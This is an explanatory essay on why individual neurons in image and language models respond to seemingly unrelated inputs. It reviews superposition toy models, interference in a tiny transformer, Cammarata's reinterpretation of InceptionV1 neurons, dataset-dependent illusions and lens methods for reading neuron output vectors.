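| Vertical unit | 0 | 0.95 | 0.59 | −0.59 | −0.95 |
| Horizontal unit after turning the pentagon by 36° | 0.81 | −0.31 | −1 | −0.31 | 0.81 |

The vertical unit looks polysemantic at its positive pole, because B and C both raise it substantially. The horizontal unit has one strong positive response, to A, before the pentagon is turned, and responds equally to A and E afterwards. Turning the pentagon does not change the network's outputs, because $W^T W$ depends only on the angles between directions. So in this network, what a single unit responds to depends on an orientation that has no effect on behaviour.

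The order of the features around the pentagon can be arbitrary too. Five features can go around a circle in 12 orders, if rotations and mirror images count as the same order. If the features are independent, equally common and equally important, all 12 are equally good, and the random starting weights determine which one training reaches.

Real features are rarely independent, which makes the groupings less random. Elhage and colleagues trained networks on correlated features and found that those that never occurred together tended to take opposite directions, while those that always occurred together tended to take perpendicular ones. When there was no room for perpendicular directions, the features that always occurred together ended up side by side or merged into one. Cats and cars seldom appear in the same ImageNet photograph, so they are good candidates for sharing a neuron, but so are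 cats and teapots, or cars and jellyfish. Seldom occurring together narrows down which features might share a neuron, but it doesn't give them anything in common that a person would recognise as a category.

### Why neurons are special directions

There is little point in asking what a layer's individual coordinates mean if the layer can be rotated without changing the network's behaviour. The transformer's residual stream is such a layer. If its coordinates are rotated and the weights that write to it and read from it are adjusted to match, the network gives identical outputs. Researchers say the stream has no privileged basis, meaning that its coordinate axes are no more significant than any other directions.

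An MLP layer differs because the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately. For example, applying ReLU to the pair of values (1, −1) gives (1, 0). Rotating the pair by 45° first gives about (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). The results differ, so a rotation made before the ReLU cannot be undone after it. The neurons' own axes therefore matter, which is why they are called a privileged basis.

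The ReLU somewhat favors aligning features with individual neurons. When a neuron responds to one feature, its ReLU can cut off weak evidence for that feature without affecting others, but when it responds to two, the cut-off applies to their sum. Representing more features may still benefit the network more than this alignment does.

Elhage and colleagues examined this trade-off by adding a ReLU to the hidden layer, $h = \text{ReLU}(Wx)$, and training networks with ten features and five neurons. They trained 1,000 copies at each setting and looked at the best. When features were active at least half the time, every neuron was monosemantic. As features became rarer, the most important ones kept their own neurons while others began to share. When each feature was active 4% of the time or less, each corresponded to a pair of neurons. Five neurons form ten pairs, so if each feature has its own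 pair, every neuron responds to four features.

In this experiment, clean and mixed neurons appeared in the same network, and important or common features were more likely to have a neuron to themselves. It is uncertain how far this result extends to large models, because the network only had to copy its input, and the hidden ReLU is an obstacle to copying. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge that such a network will bypass the nonlinearity where possible, for example by shifting all its neurons into the range where ReLU has no effect. The nonlinearity is useful in real networks, so the researchers also trained networks to compute absolute values, which requires it because $|x| = \text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x)$. They found that these simple circuits can also share neurons.

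### Mixed neurons without superposition

Features may be few enough to fit in perpendicular directions that simply don't coincide with the neurons. Suppose a layer represents two features, $f_1$ and $f_2$, each between 0 and 1, with two neurons:

$$a_1 = f_1 + f_2, \qquad a_2 = f_1 - f_2 + 1$$

The first neuron responds to both features, so a researcher might well call it polysemantic. But the layer has as many neurons as features, and the next layer can recover each feature exactly; for example, $f_1 = (a_1 + a_2 - 1)/2$. Training might fail to separate two sparse features if they rarely occur together, because errors that arise only when both are present add little to the loss, and random variation in training or a penalty on large weights can outweigh them.

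Sometimes such a mixture is part of the computation. To multiply two numbers, a layer of ReLU neurons can use the identity

$$xy = \frac{(x+y)^2}{4} - \frac{(x-y)^2}{4}$$

and approximate each square with several straight-line pieces. Some neurons will then respond when either $x$ or $y$ is large. One could describe them as mixing $x$ and $y$, or as responding to the single quantity $x + y$, which the layer needs. This explanation is plausible when the inputs have some reason to enter the same calculation. It's much harder to apply to the language neuron that responds to citations, dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean, since a language model has no obvious use for the sum of those four.

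A layer might also use different amounts of the same activation to mean different things. If a value near 1 meant one thing and a value near 3 another, later neurons could tell them apart. For example, the combination

$$\text{ReLU}(a - 0.5) - 2\,\text{ReLU}(a - 1) + \text{ReLU}(a - 1.5)$$

equals 0.5 when $a = 1$ and zero when $a = 3$. A list of inputs that activate such a neuron would look mixed, but the number of features need not exceed the number of neurons. The assumption that a stronger activation means more of the same concept would be wrong.

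Language models can process activations in this way. In a November 2026 experiment, described in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt found a single direction that pushed a model towards four different tasks, including writing with negative sentiment, when added at four different strengths. Hewitt also found pairs of vectors that each produced one behaviour alone but an unrelated third behaviour when added together. Hewitt found these vectors by optimising for exactly these effects, so they show what a model's later layers can do with an unusual input, but not how often the model represents information like this in normal use. Hewitt sees no good reason to regard them as less natural than vectors found by other methods, and accepts that some directions may still behave linearly. Black and colleagues found a similar effect in the image model InceptionV1, where scaling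 up the activations of one layer changed what later layers represented.

At the extreme, a network may store items as codes, without any features in the usual sense. Ten neurons that are each on or off can distinguish 1,024 items. If the codes are arbitrary, each neuron is on for 512 items that may have nothing in common, and looking for a concept behind any one neuron would be a mistake, like asking what the third digit of a phone number means. Mathematicians have used such constructions to prove how much a network of a given size can memorise. Many of them need impossibly precise weights, so training is unlikely to find them, but a looser version might appear where a network has to memorise many unrelated facts. The boundary between such codes and superposition is also unclear. In the copying experiment above, some of the trained networks represented three features with two neurons, using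 what Elhage and colleagues describe as a binary code.

### Mixtures left over from initialisation

Two features can end up on the same unit by chance, even when there are plenty of units to spare. A variant of the toy model shows how. Take $n$ features and $m$ hidden units with $m$ larger than $n$, let exactly one feature be active at a time, and add a penalty $\lambda$ on the total size of the hidden activations. Such a penalty creates a privileged basis without a hidden nonlinearity, because it is cheapest for a feature to use a single unit. Ignoring interference and constant factors, the weight from feature $i$ to unit $k$ changes during training at the rate

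$$(1 - \|W_i\|^2)\,W_{ik} - \lambda\,\text{sign}(W_{ik})$$

The first term makes each weight grow in proportion to its current size, and the second shrinks them all by the same amount. The weight that starts largest therefore outgrows the others, which fall to zero. Since the starting weights are random, each feature ends up represented by a random unit.

If two features settle on the same unit with the same sign, they interfere, and training pushes them apart. If they have opposite signs, the output ReLU removes the interference, as it did for $W = [1, -1]$, and nothing separates them. There are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs of features. Each has a $1/m$ chance of landing on the same unit and then an even chance of having opposite signs, so the expected number of shared units is roughly

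$$\frac{n(n-1)}{4m}$$

With 100 features and 1,000 units, the expected number of polysemantic units is about 2.5, even though 100 units would be enough to give each feature its own. The number falls in inverse proportion to the layer's width, whereas superposition would predict a drop to zero once there are as many units as features.

In this version, a shared unit's positive activations respond to one category and its negative activations to another. That could happen in a gated neuron, but it can't explain the cat-and-car neuron, whose activation is never negative. A chance overlap there would have to persist for some other reason, for instance because cats and cars so rarely occur together that training put little pressure on the network to separate them.

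### Compression in the stream or in the neurons

Superposition could occur in transformers without occurring in their neurons. In November 2026, Linsefors argued in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* that a typical transformer stores extra features in nearly perpendicular directions in the residual stream but not in its MLP neurons. The claim is about well-trained networks at or near full capacity, since a network with spare capacity would not need compression anywhere.

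One premise is that superposition everywhere would cause too much noise. In a stream with 4,096 dimensions, two features that point in random directions typically overlap by about 1/64. If a neuron reads one feature while 100 others are active at the same strength, the overlaps partly cancel and leave an error of about 0.16, which the neuron can filter out by not responding to weak signals. If the neurons themselves also held features in superposition, each layer would add a further error when its output returned to the stream, and the noise would accumulate in later layers.

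The amount of noise a network can tolerate depends on how many features are active together and how accurately it needs to read them. The absolute-value experiment shows that small networks can compute despite some interference. A second apparent example is more doubtful. In *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2025) examined a toy model that seemed to compute 100 functions with 50 neurons. It did better than expected for a network that computes only 50 of them, but they found that it relied on a noisy residual stream that mixed its inputs, and concluded that it was probably not computing in superposition. This gives Linsefors some support, though one failed example doesn't show that larger networks never compute in superposition.

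Linsefors also holds that the residual stream needs compression much more than the neurons do. The architecture makes this plausible. An MLP block commonly has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, and every layer writes to the same stream. In a model with 32 such layers, 128 neurons write to the stream for each of its dimensions, so only a small fraction of their output vectors can be mutually perpendicular. But this ratio doesn't determine how many functions would be worth computing within a layer. If there are ten times as many useful functions as neurons, the neurons need compression too.

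A network could in principle correct the errors that superposition causes, but Linsefors thinks this is probably not worthwhile. In the pentagon, a negative bias removed the false readings but also weakened genuine ones. A more accurate correction might require extra neurons, which the network could instead use to represent features directly. Whether correction is worthwhile likely depends on how rare the features are, because errors occur less often when features are rarer.

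The remaining premise is empirical. VPD, a method that splits a network's weights into simpler components, found fewer active components in the MLP layers than there were neurons. If each component does one job, there are enough neurons for each job to have its own. But VPD could undercount the jobs by merging several into one component or missing those that matter only on rare inputs. Sparse autoencoders often find more features than neurons, but their count also depends on the researcher's settings.

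Linsefors considers how a language model could know more facts than it has neurons. One possible answer is that several neurons with broader roles could together identify a fact, just as a few binary digits can distinguish many items. A fact then wouldn't need its own neuron or direction.

If Linsefors is right, mixed neurons in transformers need another explanation. The compressed stream could explain some of the mixing, because a neuron that reads one direction also responds to every direction that overlaps with it. In a wide stream, most of these responses should be weak, so it is harder to explain a neuron that fires strongly for two unrelated concepts, unless several overlaps add up or the two concepts' directions are unusually close.

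### Interference in a trained language model

A real but tiny language model now provides direct evidence for the residual-stream part of this account. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (August 2026), Turner, Wu and Batson trained a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters on English text and code. The model had a 256-dimensional residual stream, 1,024 MLP neurons and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens.

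They then calculated the model's virtual weights, which express the direct effect of one component on another through the stream. The simplest kind connects an input token to the score of a possible next token. The model has about 16.8 million of these connections, all computed from two matrices that together contain about 2.1 million numbers. Training therefore cannot set each connection independently, and raising a helpful one also changes others, including some that make no sense.

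In one example, the model correctly completes "ACETYLCHOLINE" by predicting "E" after the token "IN". The largest direct connection from "IN" leads to "utions", which never followed "IN" in the training text. The direct path ranked "Mrs" highest, attention ranked "ely" highest and the MLP block ranked "ATION" highest. The model still predicted "E" because all three gave it a fairly high score.

To find out which connections matter, Turner and colleagues measured two things. The effectiveness of a weight is the size of its influence on the predicted probabilities. For a weight $w$ from a source with activation $s$ to the score of token $j$, it is

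$$\tfrac{1}{2} w^2\, \mathbb{E}\left[s^2\, p_j (1 - p_j)\right]$$

where $p_j$ is the probability that the model gives to token $j$. A large weight can thus have little effect if its target is never a plausible next token. Helpfulness is the average rise in the model's loss when someone removes the weight, so a harmful weight has negative helpfulness. The connection from "IN" to "utions" was harmful, but its effectiveness was about a thousandth of that of the strongest connections from "IN".

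The pattern held across the model. Removing the least effective 70% of virtual weights raised the loss by only about 0.01, from 3.38. In a sample of 1,111 weights, the vast majority of the most effective were helpful, and the most effective helpful weight of each type was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. A weight's size was a much poorer guide to its usefulness. Some of the largest weights were useful, such as those from a Chinese-text feature to the first bytes of Chinese characters, but others were interference.

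Interference is therefore real in this model, and it remains after training where it does little damage. But the study doesn't test whether MLP neurons are in superposition. Turner and colleagues replaced the neurons with a dictionary of 4,096 learned features before calculating the weights, partly because neurons tend to be polysemantic. Their clearest example, from "IN" to "utions", bypasses the MLP block. Removing interference also didn't leave a simple model. About 48% of a sample of 7,765 virtual weights had positive average helpfulness, which suggests well over 100 million such weights in total, many with tiny effects.

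For a neuron, the equivalent of the "utions" connection would be a response that exists only because two directions overlap. Under the selection test, the response would be a by-product, since training kept the weights despite it. A researcher who counted every response equally would include it in the neuron's meaning.

### From causes to categories

Superposition gives the clearest reason to doubt that a mixed neuron stands for one category. It groups features because they rarely interfere, and the network can still recover each one when it occurs alone. The toy network with $W = [1, -1]$ puts two features on one unit but never treats them as alike in its outputs. In a real network, a different random start could pair "cat" with another feature and barely change the network's accuracy. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata agrees about what superposition would imply, but argues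 that it was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1 and that most groupings there have a reason.

Accidental sharing is just as arbitrary as sharing caused by superposition, and training copies of a network from different random starts should reveal this. Giving a network enough neurons for all its features removes the need for superposition, whereas accidental sharing should decline gradually as neurons are added.

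With the other causes, a neuron may stand for one category, several, or none. A neuron that carries $x + y$ as a step in a multiplication has one role, and the sum predicts its response to new inputs. A neuron whose meaning changes with its level of activation may stand for a different category in each range. If a neuron is one digit of an arbitrary code, the items that activate it form no category, although the complete code may identify each item perfectly.

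## Whether the unrelated inputs share a hidden property

An image classifier has to sort pictures into named categories only at its output. Its middle layers can group them in any way that helps, so cats and cars might share a property that the network uses but people easily miss in a photograph. To apply the shared-property test, a researcher guesses the property and works out which other inputs should activate the neuron if the guess is right.

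### The sleekness test

AISafety.info, a website that explains AI safety to newcomers, considers whether the cat-and-car neuron really detects sleekness. If it does, then when researchers synthesise many different images that activate it strongly, some should contain other sleek things, such as snakes or ferrets. The website reports that researchers ran experiments like this on similar neurons and found only cats and cars.

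For the neuron in InceptionV1, "only cats and cars" is slightly too neat, because the varied images in *Feature Visualization* also showed foxes. Much depends on how the algorithm made the images vary. For each image it computes a table of numbers

$$G_{ij} = \sum_{x,y} A_i(x,y)\,A_j(x,y)$$

where $A_i(x,y)$ is the activation of neuron $i$ in some layer at position $(x,y)$. The table records which neurons are active together. The algorithm then measures how similar the tables of each pair of images are, by the cosine of the angle between them, and subtracts the total from its score.

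Because the table sums over every position, it mostly reflects textures and small shapes, not where they are in the picture. Replacing fur with metal therefore raises the algorithm's score much more than changing the overall outline does. If the neuron responded to an outline, we would expect the images to show different materials with roughly the same outline, and a viewer who named the objects would still report a cat, a fox and a car.

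The method can reveal a shared property when the property is easy to name. For a neuron in a later layer, it produced images of several kinds of ball. But the absence of snakes is evidence against sleekness, not other shared properties, and the strength of that evidence depends on the number of images. Suppose one in five images from a true sleekness detector would show something other than a cat or a car. If the images were independent, a set of four would contain no such image 41% of the time, and a set of twenty about 1% of the time.

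There may also be no word for the shared property. A comment on the Alignment Forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives the example of entropy, which people can't observe directly but derive to model the world better. A neuron that tracked a quantity like this could respond to pictures that seem to have nothing in common.

The possibility that the inputs share a hidden property is hard to dismiss, but it is compatible with any set of inputs, so it isn't evidence of a shared property by itself. A researcher could test for such a property without naming it by training a separate program on cat photographs alone to predict the neuron's activation, then trying it on photographs of cars. If the program predicted which cars activate the neuron, the two groups would share something, even if no one could say what. The program would have to work without the neuron's own weights,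 because with them it would succeed for any neuron.

### A V shape

Cammarata co-wrote *Zoom In* but now rejects its account of the neuron. In his October 2026 essay, which he calls a working hypothesis, he argues that the best-known examples of polysemanticity in image models were errors. He thinks the neuron detects V shapes, according to *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, a Chinese press article on the essay (Gao Yunyi, 2026). Its value rises for pointed fox faces, the fronts of cars, flames and the V-shaped jets of water from a fireboat, and falls for round faces, balls and wheels.

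Cammarata's team reached this reading after changing their method in two ways. They adjusted the penalty used in image synthesis so that the synthesized images activated the network more like real photographs do. They also looked for the inputs that most lowered the neuron's value, as well as those that most raised it. Negative values for this neuron must refer to the sum before the ReLU. The round objects may help a researcher identify what the neuron measures, but later layers receive a zero for all of them.

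The older images showed whiskers and fur, which a V shape doesn't explain. According to Gao, Cammarata's explanation is that ImageNet contains many cats and dogs, so the synthesis algorithm tended towards images of them and added details that the neuron did not require. This is plausible, and one could check it by altering the fur in photographs of cats while keeping the outline.

The flames and jets of water are good evidence for the V, because nobody who thought the neuron detected cats and cars would have expected them. But if the team found the V by looking for a common shape in pictures that included the flames, the flames can't also confirm it. V shapes are also common. Mountains, shirt collars and open books all have them, so someone determined to find a V in a set of photographs often will.

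Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay as a whole little more than a hunch, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review.

### The car-and-dog circuit

Cammarata also revisits the circuit, or group of connected neurons, that he and Olah found in 2019 and that *Zoom In* used to introduce superposition. A feature that responded to cars in one layer appeared to spread, in the next, into a set of neurons that otherwise responded to dogs. Cammarata and Olah thought that because cars and dogs seldom appear together, the network could store the car signal among the dog neurons, where a later neuron could recover it.

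A simplified case shows what recovery would require. Let $D$ be the strength of the evidence for a dog and $C$ the strength of the evidence for a car, and suppose that two of the neurons compute

$$d_1 = D + C, \qquad d_2 = D$$

A later neuron that computes $d_1 - d_2$ recovers $C$ without any contribution from the dog. If the superposition account is right, some later neuron should read a combination like this. Cammarata now reports that "nothing reads that combination".

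In his new account, Gao describes how the team used automated agents to trace gradients through the circuit and ablate parts of it. They concluded that the neurons detect whether an object is symmetrical and faces the camera, as with a dog looking into the lens or a car seen from the front. The signal then passes to the circuits that recognise dogs and to those that recognise cars. The neurons had only looked like dog neurons because the training images included far more dogs than cars, and image synthesis tended to get stuck on dogs.

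The absence of any later part of the network that recovers the separate categories is a stronger argument than the new label, "symmetrical and facing the camera". Anyone with the weights can examine the connections, and if nothing recovers the categories, there is no reason to call the arrangement storage. The label needs its own support, such as a strong response to owls, buses or chairs seen from the front and a weak one to dogs in profile.

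Cammarata knows of no second published circuit of the same kind. If he is right, the case for superposition in real image models rested on a single example that researchers had misread. This would not affect the toy model results of Elhage and colleagues, which show that training can produce superposition but not how often it does so in larger networks.

### Retraining InceptionV1

We can't infer much about the rest of a network from a new interpretation of one neuron or circuit. The last layer of the original InceptionV1 was especially hard to understand, and Gao gives an old estimate that people could make sense of only about 5% of its neurons. Cammarata blames architectural problems that made the later layers overflow, and weak interpretability tools that made the result look worse than it was. He retrained the network with more recent architectural improvements, keeping its size and training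 data the same, and found 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer easy to interpret.

He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that neurons in the smallest networks covered broader concepts. A single neuron in a small network might respond to many kinds of car, while in a larger network several neurons would each respond to specific cars. If a shortage of neurons caused superposition, the smallest networks should have mixed unrelated inputs the most.

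Gao describes a more extreme version, in which Cammarata reduced an early layer from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. The signal could not bypass this layer. All ten neurons were still interpretable. One responded to curves and loops in general, whereas the original network had used ten detectors for curves at different angles. Two more responded to various round shapes.

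These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that a network short of neurons combines whatever features rarely occur together. But the ten-neuron experiment is less decisive than it looks. In the toy models, sharing depended on features being rare. Curves appear somewhere in almost every photograph, though a curve at one angle is much rarer at any one position, so it isn't clear how much mixing superposition would predict. Shrinking a late layer, where neurons respond to particular objects, would be a harder test.

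"Easily interpretable" also leaves room for judgement. *Feature Visualization* reports that random directions in InceptionV1's activation space often seemed interpretable, though less often than individual neurons. Someone free to choose the description will find one for many things. Cammarata has put the retrained network online, so other people can at least check his descriptions.

A clean network retrained with a different architecture doesn't show that the old one was clean, because the change may have removed real mixtures. Cammarata therefore also retrained the original architecture, which still produced untidy late layers, and followed the least legible neurons he could find. He concluded that they had come to respond to too wide a range of inputs, but that the extra inputs were reasonably related to the original ones.

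### Chains of related steps

Cammarata calls this pattern of growth recursive generalisation. A neuron begins by detecting one thing, then adds related things, then things related to those. He first described the idea in a subsection of a 2021 paper on multimodal neurons, before he had watched neurons develop during training. His main example comes from a language model, where a neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Gao recounts a longer chain for images, from yellow rapeseed flowers to other yellow things, to round things, to dogs in fields of flowers, and then to broccoli.

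Someone who saw only the flowers and the broccoli would call the neuron polysemantic. It is less clear whether the whole chain forms one category. Each step joins two things that share a property, but the property changes from step to step. In the language example, the letters "iy" link the first two items and meaning links the second to the third, but no single property is shared by all three. The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein called this kind of grouping a family resemblance, using the example of games. Chess resembles other board games, some of these resemble card games, and some card games resemble ball games in having winners and losers, but he thought no feature was common to all games.

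A chain like this fails the shared-property test for a single category. A researcher who had studied only the "iy" cases would not predict a response to "do it yourself". The neuron is still more unified than an arbitrary pair would be, and is closer to "mouth" than to "bank". That helps considerably in understanding a network, because the known senses give some guidance about where to look for new ones.

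Chains of association between concepts are easy to construct afterwards. If every concept has 20 close relatives, up to 400 concepts lie two steps away and up to 160,000 lie four steps away. With enough steps, almost anything connects to almost anything else. We can link cats to cars through the word "jaguar", which names both an animal and a make of car, but that link doesn't explain why a neuron in InceptionV1 responds to both cats and cars.

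Two kinds of evidence could distinguish a real chain from an invented one. Copies of the network saved during training would show whether the responses appeared in the order the chain requires. The finished network should also respond to the intermediate cases. If yellowness and then roundness led from flowers to broccoli, a yellow ball should activate the neuron, unless training later removed that response. A neuron that responded to flowers and broccoli because of superposition would not be especially likely to respond to yellow balls. Cammarata says the pattern has held everywhere he has looked during training. This is the right kind of evidence, but it needs a count of how many neurons he followed and how many could have contradicted the pattern.

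Some apparently unrelated responses are connected more simply, by the word that comes next. Cammarata mentions a neuron for the Titanic whose stray responses often came just before the word "boat". The tool that labelled them unrelated used only the preceding text. In Shone and Dunlap (2026), *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes the word "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. An automatic description of the inputs that activated it did not mention "John". We can state the property these inputs share, that "John" would fit next, without mentioning the neuron, and it clearly predicts that the neuron should respond to other Johns too.

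### Categories built from earlier ones

In *Polysemy of Synthetic Neurons*, Pichat, Pogrund and colleagues (2025) offer a different reason to expect unity. They reject the idea that a neuron's mixed responses must come from superposition. A neuron in layer $n$ receives its input from neurons in layer $n-1$, each with its own category, and they treat these earlier categories as the neuron's sub-dimensions. They call the neuron a "categorical vector space" with these sub-dimensions as its axes, which need not be perpendicular because the earlier categories can overlap.

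Inputs that belong to only one sub-dimension may look unrelated to each other. According to Pichat and colleagues, the inputs that matter most to the model lie where several sub-dimensions intersect, and the inputs there are more alike. Suppose a neuron adds up the outputs of earlier neurons for "furry", "four-legged" and "lives indoors". A fur coat and a kitchen table might each activate it a little, but pets would activate it most strongly. The neuron would then stand for one category, and the assorted inputs that activate it weakly would lie at the edges of that category.

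Pichat and colleagues' data come from language models and compare how strongly given tokens activate a neuron with how close those tokens are in category. Such data can show that the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly resemble one another more than weaker ones do, but can't easily show why. Things that meet three conditions at once are usually more alike than things that meet any one of them, even if the conditions were chosen at random, so some extra uniformity at the intersection is expected whatever the conditions are. Pichat and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Haider and others, who found that different concepts tend to occupy separate ranges of a neuron's activation, with little overlap. If so, the strongest inputs could be alike simply because one of several unrelated concepts occupies the top range.

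The proposal is also harder to apply to transformers, because an MLP neuron takes its input from the whole residual stream, and the neurons of the preceding layer supply only part of that. The cat-and-car neuron doesn't fit the proposal well either, if it combines separate signals for cats and cars. The intersection of its sub-dimensions would be pictures of a cat and a car together, which are rare, but a photograph with only one of the two is enough to activate the neuron strongly.

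### Categories supplied by the dataset

A neuron can also look simpler than it is. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) ran a large set of sentences through BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, and read the ones that most activated a chosen neuron in the final layer. For neuron 221, these sentences suggested a simple concept. Sentences from another source suggested a different concept, and sentences from BookCorpus, a collection of books, suggested a third. The researchers found that this effect was general and reproducible in BERT.

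Anyone who had used only one of the datasets would have found a simple explanation and no sign that it was wrong. Suppose, for example, a neuron's activation rises with both the number of proper names in a sentence and the number of exclamation marks. An encyclopaedia has many names and almost no exclamation marks, so the sentences that activate the neuron most would be full of names. In a collection of children's stories, they might be full of exclamation marks. Each set of sentences would have an obvious theme, because only one of the two properties varies much in each dataset.

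Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguish a global concept direction, which tracks the same concept across all text, from a dataset-level direction, which tracks it only within one dataset. They also allow for local directions, which track a concept only in a small region of the activation space. Researchers can't tell from an explanation based on a single dataset which kind of direction they have found.

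Using more varied text helps, up to a point. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) studies neurons that promote one particular next token and argues that they are more likely to behave consistently than BERT's more general neurons. Its prompts also came from the Pile, a large mixture of text collections, and each neuron's strongest examples came from at least two of those collections. That is modest variety, and the paper acknowledges that the illusion could still arise if a neuron reached its maximum only in a particular kind of text.

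Both sides of the dispute therefore have reason to distrust datasets. Cammarata argues that a neuron with one function seemed to have several because the dataset contained too many cats and dogs. The BERT results show that a complicated neuron can seem to have a single function when researchers examine it on a limited dataset.

### Predicting new cases

A proposed property can be tested by using it to predict responses that played no part in finding it. Suppose the hypothesis is that a neuron that responds to both cats and cars is detecting a V shape. Then a plain V on a blank background should activate it, and so should a shirt collar. A wedge-shaped sports car should activate it more than a round-fronted one, and a Siamese cat more than a flat-faced Persian. If the neuron doesn't respond to the collar and responds equally to both cats, the hypothesis is wrong, however well it fits the original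 pictures.

To show that the inputs share a property, a description has to predict the neuron's responses to new kinds of input, not just to more of the same kinds. Tigges and colleagues gave a judge model written descriptions of neurons, and it could distinguish passages that activated a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This is good evidence that the descriptions are informative. But suppose a neuron responds equally often to two unrelated subjects, and half of the test passages activate it. A description that names only one subject would score about 75%, and one that lists both could score nearly 100%. High accuracy therefore rules out a description that misses half of the neuron's responses, but a list can score as well as a real category. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) announces a labelling study to test Cammarata's estimate for language models. That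 study will have the same problem if it tests only whether labels fit.

A property counts as discovered if someone states it before testing it and it correctly predicts the neuron's response to kinds of input not used to find it, including close cases that should leave the neuron inactive. It should also hold in data from a different source. "Cat or car" fails because it predicts nothing about collars, snakes or anything else that isn't a cat or a car.

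## Whether a unit has one effect on the rest of the network

The neuron could pass the use test even if cat faces and car fronts share no property, if the rest of the network responds the same way whenever it fires. A fire alarm passes in this sense, because people leave the building whether smoke set it off or someone broke a glass panel on the wall.

### The argument from a fixed output vector

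The design of a transformer gives some reason to expect each neuron to have one effect on the rest of the network. Each neuron has a fixed output vector, and the text affects only how much of that vector the neuron adds to the residual stream. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, therefore describe a neuron as a "context-gated steering vector". Steering means adding a vector to a model's activations to push its behaviour in some direction.

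A neuron that fires equally strongly for two unrelated inputs makes the same addition to the residual stream both times, so the addition doesn't indicate which input caused it. The inputs therefore seem to form one functional category, a class of inputs for which the neuron does the same job.

A fixed output vector does not show that a neuron has one function, because every neuron in an untrained network with random weights also has a fixed output vector. The neuron has one function only if the vector stands for one concept, later layers respond to it in the same way each time, and the sign of the activation stays the same.

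The sign is the easiest of these to check. If a gated neuron's output vector raises the score of "hot" and lowers that of "cold", its negative pole does the reverse, so each pole has to be judged separately. But one description can sometimes cover both. If a neuron's output vector is the same as its input vector, then while its gate term is positive, the neuron strengthens whatever amount of that vector is already in the stream. It adds a positive multiple of the vector when that amount is positive and a negative multiple when it is negative.

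Gerstner and Schütze call neurons that add roughly the same direction they detect "enrichment neurons", and those that reduce it "depletion neurons". They measured the cosine similarity between neurons' input and output weights in 12 models. Enrichment neurons dominated in the early-middle layers, and later layers tended more towards depletion. A high cosine similarity shows that a neuron adds what it detects, but the direction it detects may not stand for one concept.

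### Reading an output vector

To judge whether a vector stands for one concept, researchers need a way to describe it in words. The simplest way is to multiply the vector by $W_U$, the matrix that turns the final residual stream into scores for the next token, and see which tokens' scores increase most. This method, called the logit lens, leaves out anything later layers might do with the vector, and its results tend to be unreadable in early layers.

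Shone and Dunlap use a newer method, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, which *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduced. It measures how the final stream responds to a small change in the stream at an earlier layer $\ell$:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

The derivative is a table whose entries each give the effect of slightly changing one coordinate of the stream at position $t$ on one coordinate of the final stream at the same or a later position, $t'$. The researchers averaged this table over positions and over 1,000 prompts that resembled training text to get $J_\ell$. If we ignore a rescaling step, the token scores for an output vector $v$ are $W_U J_\ell v$, and the highest-scoring tokens are used to describe $v$. At the negative pole, the neuron adds a multiple of $-v$, which reverses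 the ranking of tokens.

Tokens don't correspond one-to-one with concepts. A vector for one concept can promote "car", "cars" and "auto", and someone has to decide that these belong together. One token can also correspond to two concepts, so a vector that promoted "bank" in texts about rivers and in texts about loans would seem to represent only one.

The number of concepts in a vector also depends on how one divides it up. Llama-3.1-8B has about 128,000 tokens but only 4,096 dimensions in its residual stream, so one can write any vector as a weighted sum of token directions in infinitely many ways. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* considers only sums of a few token directions with no negative weights, and describes the limit on the number of directions as somewhat arbitrary.

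Averaging is a bigger problem for the use test, because it keeps only what a vector makes the model more likely to say in general and discards differences between contexts. For example, the imaginary cat and car units compute $\text{ReLU}(a + f - 1)$ and $\text{ReLU}(a + w - 1)$, where $a$ is the mixed neuron, $f$ a fur neuron and $w$ a wheel neuron. If $a = 0.8$ in a picture of a car, where $w = 1$ and $f = 0$, a small increase in $a$ raises the car unit by the same amount and leaves the cat unit at zero. In a picture of a cat, the same increase raises only the cat unit. Each unit therefore rises by half the increase in $a$ on average over equal numbers of both pictures, as if every firing promoted both. The average effect is close to zero over a large collection in which most pictures contain neither a cat nor a car.

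Averaging can therefore make a vector seem to contain two effects when no single context produces both, or no effect when the neuron matters only in rare contexts. Most neurons fire strongly on a small share of text, so few of the 1,000 prompts will strongly activate a given neuron.

Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version, the J++ lens. They found that some positions contribute very noisy derivatives that corrupt the average. Their main change is to cluster the activations at each layer and fit a separate table to each cluster. The separate tables could in principle reveal when a vector has different effects in different contexts, but the method then combines them into one table per layer, using weights that mostly serve to discard the bad clusters. Its readings are therefore less noisy but still averages.

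### How often a vector carries two concepts

Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They read the output vectors with the J-lens and tested their hypotheses by switching neurons off or moving the neurons' outputs to other layers. If the figure is right, a neuron with mixed inputs will rarely have an equally mixed output vector, and researchers who studied only what makes neurons fire will have overestimated how much neurons mix unrelated concepts.

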